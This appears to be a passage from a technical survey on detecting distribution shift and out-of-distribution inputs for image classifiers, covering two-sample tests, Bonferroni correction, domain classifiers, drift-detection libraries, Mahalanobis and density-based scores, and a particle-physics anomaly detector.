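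Smoothing hides differences much finer than σ. The earlier ripple of 100 waves between 0 and 1 could raise a model's error rate by 0.32, but noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 flattens it by a factor of several hundred million. Some loss of this kind may be unavoidable. *Convergence of Empirical Measures for i.i.d. samples in W^(−α,p)* (2025) suggests that convergence rates that don't depend on dimension may require distances that discount fine-scale structure.

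### Choosing the distance between single points

Even with unlimited data, W1 between two sets of images would depend on the ground metric. The usual choice, Euclidean distance between pixel values, corresponds poorly to what the images show.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, scaled here from 0 to 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.2 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.2 × √3,072 = 11.1, although everything in it remains recognizable. Erasing an object that fills a square of 4 by 4 pixels changes only 48 values, so it moves the image by at most √48 = 6.9, even though the correct label changes if the object was a distant pedestrian. If the image is a pattern of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel inverts every value and moves it by 55.4, the greatest distance possible, yet a person would hardly notice.

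This also undermines the Lipschitz bound on harm. If a model's expected loss can rise from 0 to 1 when the pedestrian disappears, L must be at least 1/6.9, or about 0.14. The bound for the brighter images is then at least 0.14 × 11.1, or about 1.6. The loss can never rise by more than 1, so this bound is uninformative, and the model may handle bright images well.

Slicing and smoothing do not solve this problem, because they start from the same pixel distances. Engineers instead compute distances on a representation, often taken from a trained classifier, in which images with similar content should lie close together. A representation with few dimensions also makes W1 easier to estimate. But if the representation maps two images to the same point, the distance between them is zero, and a shift from one to the other cannot be detected with any amount of data.

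## Testing batches of images for shift

A monitor for an image classifier usually compares a batch of recent images with reference images from the training distribution. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) established the method that monitoring libraries still follow, which is to reduce each image to a few numbers and then run a two-sample test on those numbers. They compared many versions of this method to see which could detect a shift from the fewest images.

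### The pipeline

The experiments used two collections of small images, each with ten classes. MNIST contains handwritten digits (784 pixel values per image), and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles (3,072 values per image). Rabanser and colleagues fitted each representation on training images, then compared separate validation images with test images they had altered. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the guide to the Alibi Detect library, also recommends a reference set separate from the training data. A network is usually more confident about the images it was trained on than about new ones, so a comparison with the training images could indicate a shift when none has occurred.

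The simplest representation was the raw pixels. Principal component analysis replaced them with the 32 weighted sums of pixels that preserve the most variance, and random projection used 32 sums with random weights. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers, here 32, and reconstructs the image from them. Rabanser and colleagues tried a trained autoencoder and an untrained one with random weights. They also used an ordinary image classifier, taking either its ten class probabilities or only its predicted class. Finally, they trained a domain classifier, which predicts whether an image comes from the reference data or the new data.

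For representations with several numbers, they tried both MMD and a separate KS test on each number. They compared the counts of predicted classes with a chi-squared test and used a binomial test to check whether the domain classifier's accuracy differed from 50%.

They simulated ten shifts. Three added noise of increasing strength, and three rotated, moved and enlarged the images by increasing amounts. An adversarial shift made small pixel changes designed to fool the classifier, and a "knock-out" shift removed images of one class. The last two combined a medium image change with either a knock-out or a test set from a single class. They altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the images and tested batches of 10 to 10,000 images. They tested MMD only on batches of up to 1,000 because the computation it needs grows steeply with batch size.

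### Correcting for many tests

Running a separate KS test on each feature raises the chance of a false alarm. At the 5% level, ten independent tests on unshifted data give at least one false alarm 40% of the time, and 784 tests almost always do. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, d, so the monitor raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/d. The probability of at least one false alarm is no more than the sum of the individual tests' false-alarm probabilities, so the overall rate is at most d × 0.05/d = 5%, even if the features depend on one another.

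The correction makes each test less sensitive. Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022), in *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, give the standard formula for the p-value of a KS statistic D. For two samples of n points each, its leading term is

p ≈ 2 exp(−n D²)

Setting p to 0.05 gives D = 1.36 √(2/n), the smallest gap that counts as significant. With d features, p must fall to 0.05/d, so the smallest significant gap becomes D = √(ln(40d)/n).

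| Features tested | 100 images per sample | 10,000 images | 1,000,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.019 | 0.0019 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.024 | 0.0024 |
| 784 | 0.32 | 0.032 | 0.0032 |
| 3,072 | 0.34 | 0.034 | 0.0034 |

Because d appears inside a logarithm, the correction raises the threshold slowly as d grows. Going from one feature to 3,072 less than doubles the threshold, and using about three times as many images makes up for the increase. This may be why Rabanser and colleagues found that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD, a result that surprised them.

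The correction is stricter than necessary when features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. Seldon warns that the real false-alarm rate can then be up to d times lower than intended. This limit is reached when all d features are identical, because the d tests then amount to a single test at level 0.05/d. Alibi Detect also offers a less conservative correction that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features it flags.

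### Black-box shift detection

Lipton, Wang and Smola introduced the idea of testing a classifier's outputs in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). They imagine a model that looks for pneumonia in X-rays. For months it labels about 0.1% of patients positive, in line with its training data, and then one week in January it labels 5% positive. Because the model is the same, its inputs must have changed.

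Under label shift, the sick patients still look like earlier sick patients, and the healthy ones like earlier healthy ones. The model therefore gives each output as often as before for each true label. Writing ŷ for the output and y for the true label,

Q(ŷ) = Σ P(ŷ | y) Q(y)

where the sum runs over the labels, P refers to training and Q to deployment. Suppose the model catches 80% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 0.02% of healthy patients. If 0.1% of patients are sick, it labels 0.1% positive. For it to label 5% positive, the share of sick patients must be about 6.2%, because 0.8 × 0.062 + 0.0002 × 0.938 ≈ 0.05.

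Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift, a model's output frequencies change if and only if the label frequencies do. The proof requires that every class in deployment also occurs in training, and that no two sets of label frequencies produce the same output frequencies. A model that flagged sick and healthy patients equally often would break the second condition. The model doesn't have to be accurate, although a better one gives a more powerful test. In their MNIST experiment, a KS test on the outputs detected missing 5s more reliably than a kernel test on the images, and did nearly as well as a test that used the true labels.

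Without the label-shift assumption, a change in the distribution of outputs still implies a change in the inputs, because a fixed model gives the same output distribution for the same input distribution. But the inputs can change while the output distribution stays the same. The estimate of 6.2% would also be wrong if, say, a new X-ray machine had caused the extra positives.

### Domain classifiers as two-sample tests

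A domain classifier learns to tell the two samples apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure:

1. Label the reference images 0 and the new images 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

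If nothing has shifted, each guess has a 1/2 chance of being correct. With n test images, the accuracy varies around 1/2 with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). Accuracy must exceed about 58% to be significant with 100 test images, but only 50.8% with 10,000.

The accuracy also indicates the size of the shift. When the two samples are the same size, the best possible classifier achieves an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance. For the sensor readings {1, 2, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4, 5}, TV is 1/4 and the best accuracy is 62.5%. Twice a classifier's true advantage over chance is therefore a lower bound on TV. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses this doubled advantage to measure shifts between driving conditions.

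The method needs data for both training and testing, which is a handicap with small batches. A classifier with a true accuracy of 60% detects the shift about 64% of the time with 100 test images and 99% of the time with 400, according to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula. A more flexible classifier may find subtler differences, but it needs more training images, which leaves fewer for the test. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) shows that this test is almost a special case of MMD, with a kernel that the classifier defines, and proposes training the kernel to maximize the test's power instead of the classifier's accuracy.

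### Detection rates

The table gives the share of all simulated shifts that Rabanser and colleagues detected on MNIST and CIFAR-10, for four of their eight batch sizes.

| Representation | Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components | KS | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Random projection | KS | 15% | 27% | 55% | 68% |
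| Untrained autoencoder | KS | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Trained autoencoder | KS | 18% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Class probabilities | KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted class | Chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | Binomial | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Class probabilities | MMD | 16% | 35% | 50% | – |

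KS tests on the class probabilities were the best method overall. They are also convenient, because anyone who runs a classifier already has its outputs. But with 100 images, they missed more than half the shifts. At that batch size, they detected 25% of shifts when a tenth of the images were altered and 64% when all of them were.

The next table shows this method's results for each shift. Each figure comes from 30 tests, of which one or two would raise an alarm by chance.

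| Shift | 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Medium noise | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Small image change | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Medium image change | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Large image change | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Adversarial changes | 43% | 83% | 90% |
| Knock-out of one class | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Medium image change and knock-out | 93% | 100% | 100% |
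| Medium image change, one class only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The class probabilities probably did best for three reasons. There are only ten of them, so the Bonferroni correction is milder. By the formula above, detecting a gap of a given size in one of ten features takes about half as many images as in one of 3,072. The classifier has also learned to respond to differences between classes and to ignore much of the other variation. Finally, probabilities carry more information than predicted classes, since a blurred image may lower the classifier's confidence without changing the class it predicts.

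The choice of test also mattered. With MMD, the same probabilities gave the worst result of any representation at 1,000 images. Classifiers often put nearly all the probability on one class. A fall from 0.999 to 0.98 is tiny compared with the distances that MMD measures, but it can greatly change the order of the values, and the KS statistic depends only on that order.

Adversarial changes show the advantage of using the classifier. They barely alter the distribution of each pixel, but they are designed to change the classifier's output. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the study and came within 3 to 5 percentage points of the original rates on average. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, KS tests on raw pixels or random projections detected none of the adversarial shifts, and MMD on raw pixels detected 7%.

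### Shifts that leave the representation unchanged

Rabanser and colleagues warn that it is easy to construct a shift in the images that leaves the distribution of a reduced representation unchanged. They speculate that such shifts are very unlikely unless an adversary designs them.

Distances computed on a classifier's outputs may miss a harmful shift if the classifier relies on the wrong feature. Suppose a classifier recognizes cows by the grass around them, and sheep replace the cows in the same fields. The classifier labels every sheep a cow, so its outputs stay the same and every distance computed on them is zero.

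The tests in the study also made the opposite error, raising an alarm over a harmless shift. In one experiment, the classifier learned to recognize 100 objects from photographs of one side and then classified photographs of the other side. The tests detected the shift, but accuracy did not fall.

Another harmless shift appeared between MNIST's official training and test sets, which are supposed to be a random split. Many of the images the domain classifier ranked as most distinctive were 6s, and the 6s in the training set lean slightly further to the right. A KS test on the pixels of the 6s gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/784, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵. To judge harm, Rabanser and colleagues suggested labelling the images the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new data and checking the model's accuracy on them. Hospitals have since tried tests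 that target harm more directly.

### Significance is not size

With a million images in each sample, a KS gap of 0.002 is statistically significant, but few users would notice it. The shares of the two samples that fall below any given threshold differ by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Eck and colleagues saw this at IBM, where they monitored three sales-forecasting models in March 2022. One data set had 332,000 combinations of product and location, enough to make a gap of 0.0033 significant. On March 20, the gap between the model's predictions in training and in production was 0.065, about twenty times that threshold, but the forecast errors remained stable. Every KS test they reported was highly significant, and none coincided with a meaningful change in performance. The evidence is limited because the models worked well all month, so there was no failure for the tests to predict.

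Careless sampling can also produce false alarms in large data sets. At Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, Pullu and colleagues tested a table of 137.5 million rows. They added an artificial label to each row and, partway through the table, changed how the label depended on the other columns. Bonferroni-corrected KS tests raised an alarm in all 50 segments of the table, including those before the change.

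Sample size alone was not the cause. The tests compared the first 10,000 rows of a reference table with the first 20,000 rows of each segment, and two columns of identification numbers differed by about 0.20 whether or not the label had changed. The real change in the label produced a difference of only 0.06. The threshold for samples of these sizes and 11 columns is about 0.02. Pullu and colleagues suggest removing the identification columns or sampling the reference table and the segments in the same way.

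A fast approximation of MMD did much better once its threshold was set using segments from before the change. When the change was strong, it detected 80% of the affected segments with a false-alarm rate of 3%, although that rate was computed partly on the data used to set the threshold. It detected nothing when the change flipped fewer than 0.6% of the labels.

### The same test in different libraries

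Most engineers rely on a library for these tests. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared several libraries on aerial and satellite images, with drones in mind. They trained three neural networks to classify scenes from the RESISC45 collection, then tested them on matching classes from two others, AID and UCMerced. Both shifts were harmful, reducing accuracy from about 98% to between 88% and 93% on AID and to between 84% and 91% on UCMerced.

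The detectors worked on the numbers that each network computes just before its final layer, in windows of 16, 32 or 64 images. From Alibi Detect, Almansour and Tonguz took KS, MMD and two other tests. One of these, Cramér–von Mises, adds up the squared gaps between the cumulative curves instead of taking the largest gap. From a library called NannyML they took KS, Wasserstein, Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger detectors. The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of probabilities:

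H(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))² )

Like total variation, it ignores how far apart values are, and it equals 1/2 for both deployments of the sensor.

Larger windows generally raised the detection rate, which is the share of shifted windows that a detector flags. With the smallest network and the UCMerced images, Cramér–von Mises detected the shift consistently even with 16 images, while the Hellinger detector rarely detected it in small windows. The results varied with the network and the shift, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere. A detector that always raised an alarm would have a detection rate of 100%, so judging a detector also requires its false-alarm rate for the same windows.

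KS was the only test that both libraries provided, and it ran faster in Alibi Detect. MMD was faster still because it used a graphics processor. These times don't include collecting the images. A drone that takes one picture a second needs about a minute to fill a window of 64.

Libraries can also reach opposite conclusions with the same test. *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (Müller, Abdelaal and Stjelja, 2024) compared one year of outdoor temperatures near a Finnish university building with the next two years. KS tests in Alibi Detect and another library, Evidently AI, found overwhelming evidence of a shift, while NannyML's KS detector flagged nothing.

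The difference comes from how the libraries set their thresholds. Alibi Detect and Evidently AI raise an alarm when the p-value for the whole period is below 0.05. NannyML splits the new data into chunks and by default flags a chunk only if its distance is more than three standard deviations from the average distance in the training data. Even in the training data, a winter chunk always differs from a full year of temperatures, so seasonal data probably pushed this threshold very high. NannyML's rule is less likely to flag a tiny but statistically significant shift, but it can miss a real one if the training data vary a lot.

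Distances computed by different software libraries may not be comparable. Using data from sensors in an office room, Müller and colleagues obtained Wasserstein distances of 0.27 for carbon dioxide and 1.35 for temperature with Evidently AI. With NannyML they obtained 9.31 and 0.23, which reverses the order, most likely because one library rescales each variable and the other uses raw units. An alarm threshold of 0.1, Evidently AI's default, would therefore correspond to quite a different amount of shift in NannyML.

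## Flagging single images from outside the training data

A diagnostic tool may have to assess each scan as it arrives, rather than after a thousand images have been collected for a batch test. Out-of-distribution detectors score each input and flag it if the score is above a threshold, which engineers often set so that 95% of ordinary images pass.

### The distance from one point to many

With only one input, W1 is that input's average distance to the training data, so it can fail to distinguish an input that falls between clusters from the training data itself. If half the training readings are −10 and half are +10, every reading from −10 to +10 scores 10, so any threshold that flags a reading of 0 also flags the training readings.

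W2 does even worse. Its square is the average squared distance, which splits into two parts:

W2(x, P)² = |x − μ|² + V

Here μ is the mean of the training data and V is the data's average squared distance from that mean. V is the same for every input, so W2 ranks inputs only by their distance from the mean and gives the reading of 0 the lowest score.

A detector can avoid this by looking only at the closest training data. The nearest-neighbour score is

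s(x) = min over training points xᵢ of d(x, xᵢ)

Many detectors use the distance to the k-th nearest training point rather than the nearest, so that a single stray training example cannot make inputs near it seem ordinary. Both methods require storing the training data and searching it for each new input.

The Mahalanobis score replaces the stored data with a summary. In the usual version, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, credit to a 2018 paper by Kimin Lee and colleagues, the engineer takes the representation h(x) that a classifier computes just before its final layer. From the training images the engineer calculates the mean representation μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the representations spread around those means. The score is

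s(x) = min over classes c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ scales the deviation in each direction relative to the data's spread there. A deviation of 2 adds little to the distance in a direction where the standard deviation is 5, but a lot where it is 0.1.

The table compares the four scores on the sensor readings. The Mahalanobis score here uses −10 and +10 as the means of two classes, each with a standard deviation of 1.

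| New reading | W1 | W2 | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (middle of the gap) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 (inside the gap) | 10 | 11.2 | 5 | 25 |
| 10 (same as training) | 10 | 14.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 (just outside) | 12 | 15.6 | 2 | 4 |

Only the last two scores identify the gap. Both still depend on the ground metric, so engineers usually compute them on a representation of the images.

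### Wasserstein distance on a classifier's output

Wasserstein distance has more to work with if a single input produces a distribution, and a classifier's output is one, because it assigns a probability to each class. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *WOOD*, measure how far this output is from complete certainty. Let f be the predicted probabilities and let yᵏ put all the probability on class k. The score is

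s(x) = min over classes k of W(f, yᵏ)

The only possible plan moves all the probability to class k. If moving probability between any two classes costs 1, this plan costs 1 − f_k, so the score is 1 minus the largest class probability. This is equivalent to the maximum softmax probability, a baseline from 2016. Wang and colleagues also try costs that depend on the prediction, which give a score of 1 − Σ f_k². For a prediction of 90% cat and 10% dog, the two scores are 0.10 and 0.18. With ten classes, both reach their maximum of 0.9 when all classes are equally likely.

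Both scores therefore measure the classifier's uncertainty and can be computed without optimal transport. A distance between classes that put cat closer to dog than to truck would add information, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

WOOD's distinguishing feature is its training loss, which is the usual classification loss minus β times the average score on a set of auxiliary outliers. This trains the classifier to be uncertain about the outliers. In the experiments, β was 0.1, and each training step used 50 ordinary images and 10 outliers.

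WOOD detected almost all the outliers in tests by Wang and colleagues, who trained a classifier on CIFAR-10. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, WOOD missed 0.05% of the images from SVHN, a collection of photographed street numbers, while the Mahalanobis score missed 19%. When the outliers were cropped images from TinyImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, WOOD missed almost none and the Mahalanobis score missed 49%.

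This comparison favours WOOD, because the classifier behind the Mahalanobis score was not trained on outliers. The auxiliary outliers also seem to have come from the same collections as the test outliers, since Wang and colleagues list no other collections. The results therefore give little indication of performance on unfamiliar kinds of outliers.

A Bayesian neural network is another way to get a distribution from one input, because its weights are random. *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yeh and Yang, 2025) uses W2 to measure how much the network's pattern of activity for an input varies with the weights.

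### Density models and street numbers

A classifier learns only what separates its classes. A density model seems better suited to the task, because it learns the distribution of the images themselves. Training maximizes the probability density, or likelihood, that the model assigns to the training images. An engineer could then flag any image with a low density, as Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994.

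Flagging low-likelihood images can fail because a generative model may assign higher likelihood to images unlike its training data than to images like it. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, then tested it on images of street numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits and street numbers 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits in favour of the street numbers.

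A model trained on pictures of clothing also gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. The same effect appeared in two other common types of density model, variational autoencoders and PixelCNNs. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and the gap was present throughout training. However, a model trained on street numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than street numbers.

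Nalisnick and colleagues explained this with the means and variances of the pixels. The idea is easiest to see if the model is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² in every dimension. The average log density of a set of images is then

constant − (average squared distance from μ) / (2σ²)

Images with the same mean as the training data but less variance are closer to μ on average, so they get a higher density. The street numbers in SVHN have similar average pixel values to CIFAR-10's images, but their total variance across pixels is lower in each colour channel (49.6 against 61.9 in the first). Nalisnick and colleagues write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. An approximation for a simplified version of Glow also predicted a higher likelihood for SVHN, whatever the values of the model's parameters. The explanation implies that making images greyer should raise their likelihood, and it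 did. Images of one uniform colour scored best, at 0.59 bits.

### The densest point is not a typical one

The model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images that look like street numbers, even though it gives street numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that this mismatch is a general feature of high-dimensional distributions.

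A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions with mean 0 and variance 1 in each has its highest density at the centre. A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so nearly every sample lies about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 from the centre. The standard deviation of this distance is only about 0.7, so the samples form a thin shell. The density at the centre is about e^1,536 times the density in the shell, but the region around the centre has so little volume that samples almost never fall there. If the centre represents a plain grey image, this Gaussian will almost never generate one.

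*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives the centre of such a Gaussian as an example of an outlier that a density threshold cannot detect. The distances described earlier also fail to detect it. The next table compares the centre with an ordinary new sample, given 10,000 training points and a single class.

| Score | Ordinary sample | Centre |
|---|---|---|
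| W1 (average distance) | 78.4 | 55.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | about 75 | about 53 |
| Mahalanobis | about 3,072 | 0 |
| Log density, relative to the centre | about −1,536 | 0 |

The centre looks more ordinary than a real sample on all four scores. Nearest-neighbour distance detected the gap between −10 and +10, but here even an ordinary sample is far from its nearest training point.

The remedy that Nalisnick and colleagues propose is to flag densities that are too high as well as too low. For a batch of M inputs, their typicality test computes

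| (1/M) Σ (−log p(x_m)) − H |

where H is the average of −log p over the training data. They set the threshold by drawing many batches of the same size from a validation set. For a single point in the Gaussian example, the value for the centre is 1,536, while ordinary samples typically differ from H by about 39 or less.

The test detected outliers in several cases where a density threshold had failed, but its success varied greatly with the type of density model. It also misses outliers that have an ordinary density. In the Gaussian example, a point with 55.4 in one coordinate and 0 in all the others passes the test, although no sample would look like that.

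Researchers have disagreed about how much typicality explains. Hyunsun Choi and colleagues, who found the same failure independently, concluded that typicality was not a crucial factor. In 2020, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues pointed to the design of flow models such as Glow, whose layers favour some kinds of structure over others. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* notes that typical sets are hard to define outside simple cases. One workaround is to map images to a Gaussian and use its shell as the typical set, but this may require a much more accurate model than generating realistic pictures does.

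Other fixes change the score or how the model is trained, but none is a general solution. Jie Ren and colleagues divided an image's likelihood by its likelihood under a second model, trained on perturbed images to represent the background. Choi and colleagues combined the likelihoods from several models, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues showed the model outliers during training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) adds a penalty for atypical inputs to a measure of how poorly a model reproduces the input.

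Li and colleagues argue that a better density model is not necessarily better at detecting outliers. Suppose ordinary readings follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and outliers a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect density model of the ordinary readings flags those far from 0 on either side, but most outliers are above 0, so flagging only high readings works better. A common measure of detection performance is the AUROC, the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random ordinary input, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The perfect density model has an AUROC of 0.86, whereas flagging high readings gives 0.92. A Gaussian density model would produce the better ranking only if its mean were infinitely far below the true mean.

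### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is an outlier are

p(outlier | x) / p(ordinary | x) = [p(x | outlier) / p(x | ordinary)] × prior odds

The domain classifiers used in batch testing can estimate the ratio in brackets because they have a sample of the new data. A detector that scores one image at a time has no such sample, so it measures something other than whether the image came from another distribution. Li and colleagues make this their main objection to detectors built on classifiers. The Mahalanobis score measures whether the classifier's representation of an image is unusual, and the maximum softmax probability measures whether the classifier is uncertain about the label.

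The paper's simplest experiment used a network trained to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. The network was then tested on images of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so its representations of the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

To find out whether larger networks have the same problem, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell ordinary images from outliers using the networks' representations. This "oracle" has an advantage over a real detector because it is trained on examples of the outliers. For networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, even the oracle could not fully separate a difficult set of unfamiliar objects from ordinary images. Its AUROC was still below 95% with the largest network they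 tried. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate the same representations better.

Real detectors fell well short of the oracle. One reason is that the Mahalanobis score uses every direction in the representation, including many irrelevant to a given set of outliers. Keeping only the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the best directions for one set of outliers made the score worse on others, so an engineer could not choose them in advance.

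Uncertainty scores both flagged ordinary images and missed outliers. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, which makes classifiers' predictions uncertain. When Li and colleagues compared these ordinary images with outliers, the uncertainty scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary photographs. Across 14 networks, uncertainty scores missed more than 60% of outliers on average at a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images.

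Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies:

- Training on outliers, as WOOD does, improved detection on most of their benchmarks. But it reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in unfamiliar styles or conditions.
- Adding an extra class for outliers worked only for outliers like those in training. A network that learned the extra class from cups and skyscrapers recognized bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice.
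- Measuring the network's uncertainty about its own parameters became less useful as the training set grew. With enough data the parameters are nearly certain, but outliers still exist.

One possible reply is that engineers often care more about whether the model will misclassify an image than about where the image came from. They may want to flag a photograph of several objects even though it belongs to the training distribution, and to accept a noisy photograph that the model classifies correctly. This reply does not justify the detector that accepts dogs as cats, because those images are outside the training distribution and the model also misclassifies them.

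### Weighing a shift by the model's sensitivity

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, ask directly whether a shift affects the model. Their score combines the model's output f with the density p of the training data:

Lf(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

The gradient ∇f points in the direction where the output rises fastest, and Δf measures the output's curvature. The vector ∇log p points towards denser regions of the training data. Kozyra and Reinert estimate it with a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images.

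Under mild conditions, the average of Lf over the training distribution is exactly zero. Over a deployment distribution with density q, it is

−E_q [ ∇f(X) · ∇log( q(X)/p(X) ) ]

The second factor describes the direction of the shift, so the average is large if the shift moves data in directions that change the model's output, and zero if it moves them only in directions that don't. To score a single image, Kozyra and Reinert calculate Lf and subtract its average over training images, which corrects for some of the error in the diffusion model.

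The first experiment used a two-dimensional Gaussian and a small network trained to predict x₂ − x₁, with test data shifted a distance of 10 in various directions. For the exact function x₂ − x₁, Lf is x₁ − x₂. The average of Lf stays at 0 when both coordinates rise equally, but reaches 14.1 when x₁ rises and x₂ falls by the same amount. The network's errors followed the same pattern, while the density score was nearly the same in every direction.

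This example also shows that a model can be sensitive to a shift without making errors. A model that computed x₂ − x₁ exactly would make no mistakes anywhere, but its score would still reach 14.1. Conversely, if a model ignores a feature it should use, a shift in that feature may cause errors without affecting the score.

The score worked as intended on handwritten digits. Moving them around a larger frame changed neither the classifier's accuracy nor the score, whereas rotating them lowered accuracy and raised the score. Kozyra and Reinert then compared TASTE with other detectors on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives AUROC for some of the methods. The energy score is calculated from the classifier's outputs before they become probabilities, and ViM combines those outputs with the representation. The ImageNet figures for TASTE are for an extended version that considers many classes instead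 of only the predicted one.

| Score | CIFAR-10, other collections | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-10, adversarial | ImageNet, other collections | ImageNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Energy | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
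| ViM | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| TASTE | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

No method was best on every test. TASTE did well on adversarial images, which are designed to exploit the model's sensitivity. The maximum softmax probability did much worse than guessing there, because the classifier was usually more confident about adversarial images than about ordinary ones. TASTE was the weakest method in the table on images from other collections, which are the standard test of outlier detection.

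Kozyra and Reinert report that TASTE had the best overall AUROC on ImageNet, at 0.80 compared with 0.76 for the Mahalanobis score. But adversarial images account for two-thirds of the weight in their overall figures. If each of the three attacks and five outside collections counted equally, the Mahalanobis score would be ahead, at 0.83 compared with 0.82. TASTE also took about 124 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for the maximum softmax probability.

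### A case from particle physics

Wasserstein distance has helped to train a detector for single outliers, though not to score them. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) describes a search for unusual jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Some theories of dark matter predict "semivisible" jets, in which some of the particles escape detection. The theories allow many versions of these jets, so the physicists wanted a detector that trains only on ordinary jets.

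The first method was an autoencoder trained on eight measured features of each jet. Its reconstruction error served as the anomaly score, on the assumption that a network trained on ordinary jets will reconstruct unusual ones badly. This assumption failed on simulated jets from top quarks. The autoencoder reconstructed semivisible jets just as well, and its AUROC was close to 0.5. Compressing the features further did not help.

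Nothing in ordinary training prevents the network from reconstructing things it has never seen. A normalized autoencoder addresses this by turning the reconstruction error E(x) into a probability distribution:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Ω

where Ω makes the probabilities add up to 1. Any region that the network reconstructs well now has a high probability. During training, a sampling algorithm draws artificial jets from this distribution. The network learns to lower the error on real jets and raise it on artificial ones, which should confine low errors to the region of the training data.

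In practice the training was unstable. Even after the physicists modified the loss to stop it diverging, detection improved for a while and then deteriorated, because the network began to reconstruct a wider region that included some of the semivisible jets. The average errors on real and artificial jets stayed equal throughout, so the physicists could not use them to detect the deterioration. But W1 between the real and artificial jets rose sharply when the deterioration began. The physicists could therefore use W1 to decide when to stop training, without needing any examples of the jets they were looking for.

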